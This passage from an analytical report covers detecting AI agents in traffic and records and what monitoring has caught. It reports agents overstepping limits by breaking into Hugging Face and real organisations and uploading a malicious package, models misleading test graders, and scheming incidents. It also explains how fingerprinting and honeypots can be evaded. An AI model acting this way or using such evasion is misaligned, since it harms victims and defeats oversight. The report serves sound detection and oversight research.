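- investigators identify and measure other possible causes, such as changes in staffing or in how ill the patients are;
- statisticians report the size of an effect as well as its p-value, and explain what the p-value means.

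The same precautions would suit a market or platform investigation. For example, an analyst who decides whether an account's posts look coordinated should not know whether the account is already under suspicion.

### Combining several signals

Independent signals combine by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose manipulation occurs on one day in 1,000, and the index-options detector raises an alarm, which has a likelihood ratio of 6.4 (the only figure in this example that isn't invented). Trading records show that one account dominated the buying, which happens on 40 percent of manipulated days and 2 percent of other days, a ratio of 20. The account also held options that gained from the price movement, which is true of 60 percent of manipulators and 2 percent of innocent accounts, a ratio of 30. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3,840, which raises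 the odds of manipulation from 1:999 to nearly 4:1, or a 79 percent chance.

But large traders often hold options for ordinary reasons. If 20 percent of innocent accounts that dominate a day's buying also hold options that gain, the third ratio is only 60/20 = 3, and the probability falls to 28 percent. Each ratio has to measure what a signal adds to the signals already counted.

The econometrician Aart de Vos tried this approach on the de Berk case. Meester and colleagues list the likelihood ratios he used:

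- 1/2 because she never confessed
- 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood
- 7,000 for the 14 incidents
- 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion"

With prior odds of about 1 in 100,000, the odds of guilt came to 8.75 to 1, or a probability of roughly 90 percent. Meester and colleagues argue that these numbers are hard to justify, and de Vos had assumed that the four pieces of evidence were independent. The result also depends heavily on the toxicology. If that evidence is worth nothing, its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 50, and the probability of guilt drops to 15 percent.

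Some detectors average their signals instead, which can hide strong evidence. *AIMM* (2025), a stock-screening system that averages several risk scores, missed three manipulation events. In each case at least one score was above 0.6, but the other scores were low enough to keep the average below the alarm threshold of 0.5. With likelihood ratios, a missing signal counts strongly against manipulation only if manipulators usually produce it.

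### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the choice is between accusing someone and doing nothing, an accusation causes less expected harm only when the probability of guilt exceeds

cost of a wrongful accusation / (cost of a wrongful accusation + cost of a missed case)

If a wrongful accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed case, an accusation is justified only when the probability of manipulation is above 90 percent. A review needs much less evidence. If a review costs $1,000 and catching a manipulator saves $200,000, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5 percent. The alarm with a 0.64 percent chance of being real would narrowly justify a review.

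Reviewers' time may impose a stricter limit. If each review takes 20 hours and a team has 400 hours a year, the team can review only 20 of the 41 alerts that the index-options detector raised in 2024. Chen and Hybinette describe the output as "a review priority, not a verdict", and suggest ranking the days and reviewing as many as time allows, starting from the top.

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but Green and colleagues point out that more data can reduce both. Suppose account records flag 90 percent of manipulated days and one innocent day in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated to those of the price detector. If manipulation occurs on one day in 1,000, a day that both methods flag has an 85 percent chance of being real manipulation. An accusation requires 90 percent, so the investigator would need more evidence, such as messages between traders. If the price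 detector flags a day but the account records show nothing unusual, the probability falls to about 0.06 percent, and the investigator should close the case.

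## Recognising AI agents in traffic and transaction records

A suspicious account may be run by a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a task without a person approving each one. Websites and exchanges see only what the account does. Very fast activity often rules out a person, but a script can be just as fast. To tell an AI agent from a script, an observer needs signs that the software understood what it read, or traces specific to known agents.

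### Declared names and signed requests

A request to a website usually includes a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. When ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, for example, the string includes the name ChatGPT-User. But any other program can send the same text, and an agent can send the name of an ordinary browser.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, would make such names verifiable. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works roughly like this:

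1. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and says where to find the published one.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature.

An earlier draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires the signature to cover the website's name or the page's full address, and to include an expiry time. Someone who copies a signature therefore can't use it on another site or after it expires.

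A valid signature is nearly conclusive evidence of who operates the agent, unless someone has stolen the key. Signing is voluntary, so the lack of a signature is weak evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

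Agents that declare themselves are also more likely to be turned away. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 10,000 popular websites under different names, changing nothing else in the request. About 21 percent of the sites refused a visitor called ChatGPT-User but served an ordinary Chrome browser. Only 0.5 percent refused one called Firefox. An AI company's real page-fetching tool, which sites can verify by its internet address, received 77 percent of the pages that sites had refused to an imitation of it. Provable identity therefore helps, but agents still get in most easily by calling themselves browsers.

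### Browser and mouse behaviour

An AI agent that hides its identity can still be recognised by how it clicks, scrolls and types. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. Some agents pasted their text, and the others typed far faster than any person, averaging less than 10 milliseconds between keys.

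The researchers trained a classifier to decide whether a visitor was human and, if not, which of the seven agents it was. The table gives its F1 scores, first on tasks like those in its training data and then on a task left out of training.

| Evidence used | Familiar tasks | New task: flights | New task: shopping | New task: forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
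| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Browser details, such as screen size and installed fonts, seem to make the method much more reliable on new tasks. But the researchers ran several of the agents on the same few computers, while the students used their own, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the test machines. An agent that runs as an extension in its user's browser would share most of these details with the user.

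In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agents and 30 human volunteers from their behaviour without error. But a detector that wrongly flags nearly 10 percent of people would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 30 right. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recognise an agent that perfectly imitates human browsing. A developer could remove much of the signal by making the agent move the mouse gradually and type at a human pace, though the agent would then work more slowly.

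Commercial tools may rely more on what agents declare. Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it had probably identified itself.

An agent's behaviour can also indicate which AI model it uses. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks and timing of 14 models as they searched Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A classifier trained on these records had F1 scores of 45 to 96 percent for individual models, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. All 14 models used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its decisions. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, so an investigator needs examples of each model in each harness. Random delays between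 actions also weakened the classifier, but it largely recovered after training on delayed records.

### Timing and round-the-clock activity

An account that is active at every hour of the day for weeks is unlikely to be run by one person, though it may be run by a team or a script. An account without this pattern may still be run by an agent, because an agent that works only on request will tend to be active during its user's waking hours.

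Finer timing can help identify visitors, but only after many requests. Kang and colleagues identified visitors with 86 percent accuracy from the timing of complete sessions. After the first few requests, the F1 score from timing alone was only about 0.3.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how hard timing can be to interpret. One account there posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). Nearly half of the gaps between its comments were shorter than five seconds, and some comments of more than 500 characters appeared within milliseconds of each other. A person couldn't type that fast, but a script could post text prepared in advance.

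People could also prompt their agents to post, or post in their names. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify these cases using the fact that many agents woke on a fixed schedule, such as every four hours. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts that average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.25, while posts at random times give a CoV of about 1. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 percent) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8 percent).

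*Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts were irregular, but drew the opposite conclusion because many of them typically left less than a minute between actions, which it treats as a clear sign of automation. Irregular timing and short gaps could both come from agents that respond whenever something catches their attention. Li left comments out of the calculation to reduce this problem, but an agent may also write a new post in response to something it read.

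Li also used a 44-hour shutdown as a natural experiment. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, though those owners may not have dictated the posts.

### Planted instructions and writing style

Investigators can also test whether a visitor understands text. A honeypot is a deliberately vulnerable computer set up to attract attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes one from Palisade Research that contains instructions written for language models. An ordinary attack script ignores these instructions and continues through its commands, but an AI agent may read and follow them. A human attacker might also follow them, so the researchers check how quickly the response arrives.

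In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents. The latest counts on the project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, run to December 2025:

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Interactions | 16,629,593 |
| Potential agents, which responded to the planted instructions | 14 |
| Confirmed agents, which also passed the timing test | 3 |

The 14 potential agents are separate attempts from only seven internet addresses, so the real number may be smaller. But the count also misses any agent that ignored the instructions. If only one in ten followed them (an invented figure), the 14 attempts would represent about 140 attempts in total. The counts show that AI attackers existed by 2025, but they are weak evidence of how common they were, and they don't cover the more capable agents of 2026.

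This kind of test is becoming less effective. Criminals also plant instructions to hijack other people's agents, so developers train agents to ignore planted instructions. Agents can also learn to avoid honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack agent that identified 97 percent of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19 percent when it didn't.

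Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed traps that work even if the agent ignores planted instructions. For example, a fake service might release a password only after the visitor describes in writing the change it is trying to make. The agent writes the description to get the password, and its wording helps identify the model. Using both writing style and any model name the agent gave, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in a recognisable style.

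Other traps identify an agent's harness. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a masked version, so an agent that later tries to log in with the masked version reveals that its harness does this. Such tests picked the correct harness from four options in 92 percent of runs.

These figures assume that the model or harness is on the investigator's list. An attacker could also disguise the writing style by having a second model reword the text. Style alone cannot show who is in control, since a person may paste in text from a chatbot. Short social media posts are even weaker evidence, as the many false alarms in the fox8 study showed.

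### Computing power and payments

Large numbers of agents need a lot of computing power. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that the cloud computing companies that supply it could help to identify large deployments. Payments to an AI company could also link an account to a model, but usually only an investigator with legal powers could obtain the payment records. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware leaves neither kind of record.

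Transaction records can at least reveal automation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined an online marketplace where software can offer people paid jobs. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Other signs of automation included reused templates and web addresses for receiving automatic replies. These signs suggest that software posted the jobs, but a person using a simple script could produce all of them without an AI agent. Nobody can measure how accurately such signs identify AI agents without an independent list of which accounts were agents.

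### Millions of legitimate agents

Even recognising AI agents perfectly would reveal little about misconduct, because millions of people now use agents to browse, shop and send email. Wang and colleagues tested seven agent products and list 6 million users for one of them, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

Agents' share of web traffic is uncertain. In June 2026 the head of Cloudflare announced that bots had overtaken people online and credited the growth of AI agents. *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes 57.4 percent of traffic to such agents. But *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (Tech Times, 2026) gives almost the same figure for requests from all automated systems, which would include search engines. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a much lower estimate for AI bots from the data company 51Degrees. None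 of these figures isolates agents carrying out a task for a particular person.

The more ordinary visits agents make, the less it means to recognise one. Suppose that all misconduct of a certain kind comes from agents and that a detector recognises agents perfectly. The likelihood ratio is then

1 / share of innocent visits that come from agents

The likelihood ratio is 100 if agents make 1 percent of innocent visits, but 2.5 if they make 40 percent. At 40 percent, if one visit in 100,000 involves misconduct, recognising an agent would raise the probability of misconduct only to about 1 in 40,000.

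A US appeals court has also made it harder to treat an agent's presence as a violation in itself. Amazon had obtained an order that stopped Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers, but the court cancelled it in August 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the court found that Amazon was unlikely to prove a violation of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*: the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

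To recognise misconduct, an investigator needs to know what the user asked for, and a website's operator usually can't see that. If an agent orders 40 phones, it may have made a mistake or followed instructions on a malicious web page, or its user may own a phone shop.

### Making agents visible by design

Chan and colleagues propose three ways to make agents easier to oversee:

- **Agent identifiers** would show that an AI agent is involved and, if necessary, which one. An attached "agent card" could name its developer and user, and list its goals and permissions.
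- **Real-time monitoring** would let the company running the agent, or the services it uses, stop prohibited actions as they happen.
- **Activity logs** would record what the agent received and did, so that investigators could later compare its actions with its instructions.

A company may run thousands of copies of the same agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) therefore recommends identifying individual copies, so investigators can find the one involved in a complaint. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each request state the agent's name and purpose, and carry a token showing a user has authorised it. Web Bot Auth would cover only part of this, since it verifies who sent a request but not what the user wanted.

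If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, investigators could concentrate on automated visitors without them. In an invented example, 10,000 visits include 5,000 by people, 4,990 by agents following their instructions and 10 by agents violating theirs. A perfect agent detector would flag 5,000 visits, of which 0.2 percent involve misconduct. If 95 percent of the visits by agents following instructions carry identifiers and none of the other ten do, investigators have only about 260 visits to check, and about 4 percent of those involve misconduct. If the detector also mistakes 5 percent of the people for agents, that share falls to about 2 percent.

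This only works for agents whose operators avoid identification. An agent that misunderstands its task, or follows a hidden instruction on a web page, still carries a valid identifier. The identifier would help people find the relevant log after they noticed the problem, but it would not help them notice it. People who run downloadable models themselves could leave out both the identifier and the log.

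### The privacy objection

If people do much of their shopping, reading and correspondence through agents, records of the agents' activity also show what those people do. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or AI companies could use these records for surveillance. Website operators can also learn about users from their agents. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies how an agent's choice of searches and pages can reveal its user's question and, over several tasks, the user's interests. Identification can also put users at risk, because an attacker who runs a malicious site and knows which model is visiting can choose attacks that work on that model.

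An identifier need not name the user or the model. A Web Bot Auth signature can identify only the operator, and the token in *Towards an Agent-First Web* is meant to prove authorisation without revealing the user's identity. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that websites can often infer the model from an agent's behaviour, so hiding its name may give limited protection.

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting what companies collect and who can see it. A company can monitor an agent in real time without keeping a log, and keep detailed records only for risky activities. Regulators could receive statistics or records without names, and would have to show a compelling need before learning who a user was.

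These measures reduce the risk to privacy but make investigations harder. If an agent uses the same token everywhere, websites can combine their records into a profile of its user. A different token for each site would prevent this, but investigators would then need the token issuer's help to link the agent's actions across sites.

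## What outside monitoring of AI agents has caught

Few AI agents carry a verifiable identifier, so outsiders who look for misbehaving agents depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. In 2026 these reports usually came from users posting on social media, and occasionally from security teams that found an agent in their systems. Most of the serious cases were discovered only when the organisations running the agents checked their own records.

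### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research group in London, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' reports. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method and first results, and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. The Observatory also counts behaviour that is only covert or only against someone's wishes, such as deleting files despite a block on deletion.

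The first count covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 and worked as follows:

1. A program collected posts on X that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. There were 3,391,950 of them.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
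3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that a mundane error explains less well than scheming or something related to it. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and left out experiments, which reduced the total to 698 incidents.

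Of these, 516 scored 5, the minimum, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and they accept that the most damaging incidents they did find, such as deleted databases, may have been mistakes. A screenshot can show that an agent did something its user had forbidden, but it rarely shows whether the agent was pursuing a different goal or had misunderstood the instructions.

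To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 selected posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined score at 0.77. But this test is too small to measure the false-alarm rate. If Claude wrongly passed 1 in 1,000 of the posts it scored, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms, and if it wrongly passed 1 in 400, about half would be.

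### Are agents misbehaving more often?

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about the subject does not seem to explain the whole increase. A constant false-alarm rate would not explain it either, because false alarms would also have grown only about 1.7-fold.

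Wider use of agents could explain the rise, since several popular agent products came out during those five months. Suppose agents cause one reported incident per 100,000 tasks, and the number of tasks grows from 6.5 million a month to 31.9 million (invented figures). Reported incidents would rise from 65 a month to 319 even if the agents behaved as before. Comparing incidents with posts does not fully correct for this, because someone who switches from a chatbot to an agent that can delete files may complain no more often, but about more serious problems.

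Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or a change in what people report could have caused the increase. They write that researchers would need the total number of interactions to estimate how prone models are to scheme, which posts on X don't provide. They compare the Observatory to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be unreliable, but a sudden increase can show investigators where to look.

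Later counts suggest that the rise was not steady. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. But the Observatory had already counted 319 in the 32 days to March 12, so the monthly count seems to have fallen by nearly half by June before recovering, unless the Observatory changed its method. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident database, takes the July figure from a news article, so it does not independently confirm it.

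According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory's count for 2026 has passed 1,600, and software developers posted most of the year's cases. An incident enters the count only if someone notices it, recognises its importance and posts about it on X, so the Observatory misses deceptions that succeed. In one case, an agent pretended to be a different AI model for seven hours and was discovered because it confessed. If it had kept up the pretence, the user might have had nothing to post. The count could therefore fall if agents became better at hiding their deceptions.

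Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that increasingly sophisticated concealment in reported cases could be a warning before users stop noticing it. This is plausible if models get better at concealment gradually, because users would still catch some clumsy attempts.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly detector, which uses a language model to sort through security logs, had raised the alarm. After analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions, the company concluded that a system of autonomous AI agents was responsible, but it did not know which model they used. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that an agent had been in its systems for about two and a half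 days.

The agents were OpenAI's. They were taking a cybersecurity test and had gone looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

- **May 26:** Around this date, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking the test, but staff decided that the test did not need to stop.
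- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 17:** OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **July 19:** Another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate the test.
- **July 20:** The two companies compared what they had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

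OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The credentials had been exposed on the internet, so a different intruder could also have used them. But Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account during its investigation, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

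Hugging Face's logs were enough to show that an intruder had caused unusual activity and that the intruder was probably a group of AI agents. Identifying the operator and the goal required OpenAI's records. Those records also showed that the agents came from separate test runs and had shared information through messages, so the attack was less unified than it may have looked from outside.

OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

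As part of one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The security system only had to detect that the package was harmful, not work out who or what had made it.

In August, while preparing records for the outside evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. Finding something so rare requires nearly complete records, which outsiders do not normally have.

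The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident during its own tests. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI reports that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity to July 25–28 and describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

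Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* recounts Meta's announcement that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to servers through a third-party service. The case shows that the problem extended beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not evidence that outsiders could have detected the access.

The table compares the cases whose discovery the organisations described in detail.

| Case | Who noticed first | Evidence | Time until discovery |
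|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Security logs | About two and a half days |
| Claude's package on PyPI | PyPI's automatic system | The package | About an hour |
| Claude's access to real organisations' systems | Anthropic | Transcripts | Up to about seven months |
| Agents in AISI's tests | AISI's security team | Outgoing data transfers | Up to three days |

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Cases that neither the victim nor the developer noticed are missing, so recall cannot be taken as one in three. The public cases may also be unrepresentative. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, though many may be minor.

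The developers' own monitoring has had gaps too. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies also decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting. It notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

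### Warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence analysts often list the signs they would expect to see before an attack, and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this approach, known as indications and warning, to AI systems that escape human control. They wrote the report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit organisation. The scheme has five warning levels, of which the first three are:

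- **Level 0:** AI systems operate normally, with no indicators in research, testing or real use.
- **Level 1:** Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents together as Level 2, citing indicators including deception, scheming and acquiring resources without permission. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to mislead the software grading their tests, but Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

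The warning level also depends on what people have discovered and disclosed. The January and April incidents involving Claude could not have affected a public assessment made before late July, because nobody had reported them. The incidents the Observatory had recorded by March arguably already met the definition of Level 2. The scheme may still help governments decide when to ask questions, but a low level is weak evidence of safety unless someone is looking for the indicators.

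Some of the indicators leave traces that outsiders could find, but usually without the context needed to interpret them.

| Indicator | What an outsider might observe | What the outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires resources without permission | New servers or payments, with the provider's help | What the user had allowed |
| Avoids being shut down | Activity that continues | Proof that someone tried to stop it |
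| Writes code that works but is insecure | Flaws in public code | Evidence of who or what wrote it |
| Becomes less aligned over time | Changing responses to the same test | Records of private use |
| Behaves differently when tested | Its behaviour in public | The developer's test results |
| Hides its reasoning from tools that examine its internal activity | Very little | Access to the model's internals |

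For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about signs of this kind and rated 12 signs for feasibility and value. They rated transcripts that users share highly on both measures, along with agents that do far more than a task requires or use very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. They considered evidence that an agent is making unexpected outside connections or copying itself valuable but hard to obtain without a regulator's access. Round-the-clock activity scored low on value because it is easy to imitate.

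The paper came out on June 23, so the incidents disclosed in July and August are a small test of its ratings. Shared transcripts did not reveal these incidents, because the agents were taking internal tests and had no ordinary users to post transcripts. Unexpected connections were more useful. AISI discovered its incident from outgoing data transfers, but it was watching its own network rather than monitoring from outside.

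Bollinger and colleagues thought the most reliable way to detect an escaped agent was to monitor traffic to the companies that run AI models, because few companies can run the most capable models. This would work best if an agent had to send requests to an outside company. OpenAI was running its own model, so it was both the company whose agents had escaped and the one best placed to notice their traffic.

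Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to restrict their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

### Which records could reveal a hidden agent

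An agent is hardest to detect when it uses accounts and permissions that its owner gave it. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud computing business received a routine repair task and decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers could see the outage, but many ordinary faults would have looked the same to them.

The table compares the main kinds of record. Its third column uses the five claims from the start: the data are unusual, something pushed them, the push served a goal, one controller was behind it, and the controller was an AI system.

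| Records | Who holds them | Claims they can support | How an agent with legitimate accounts would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market records | Exchanges and regulators; the public sees mainly prices and volumes | Unusual data; with account names, also a push and sometimes one controller | An ordinary client |
| Platform data | Social media companies; some researchers on application | Unusual data; with device and login records, sometimes one controller | An ordinary user, perhaps a very active one |
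| Network logs | The organisation the agent visits and the one running it | Unusual data and a push; sometimes an AI system | An authorised user or program |
| Cloud and payment records | Cloud companies, AI companies and banks | One controller; sometimes an AI system | A paying customer |
| Developer transcripts | The AI company; outside reviewers by agreement | A push, a goal and an AI system | An agent whose actions reviewers can compare with its instructions |

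Market records may be especially unhelpful if AI trading agents follow the usual rules, because each order can look legitimate even when the overall effect is harmful. Combining records helps because each record supports different claims. In the Hugging Face case, one company's logs and the other's transcripts together established what neither had shown alone. But the records usually belong to different organisations, and an outsider may not be able to obtain any of them.

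Transcripts are the best evidence of a model's goal, but its stated reasons can be misleading. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had said.

Anthropic reached this conclusion partly through an experiment that normally only a developer can run. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its claim to be in a simulation therefore explains its behaviour poorly. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

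Outside reviewers can sometimes get similar access. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers an initial eight weeks, allows METR to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to speak with employees about confidential matters. However, METR began its review after Anthropic already knew about the incidents.

Such an agreement can't help when someone runs a downloadable model on their own computers, because the developer never receives the transcripts. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, investigators would have to start with the logs of the computers it reached.
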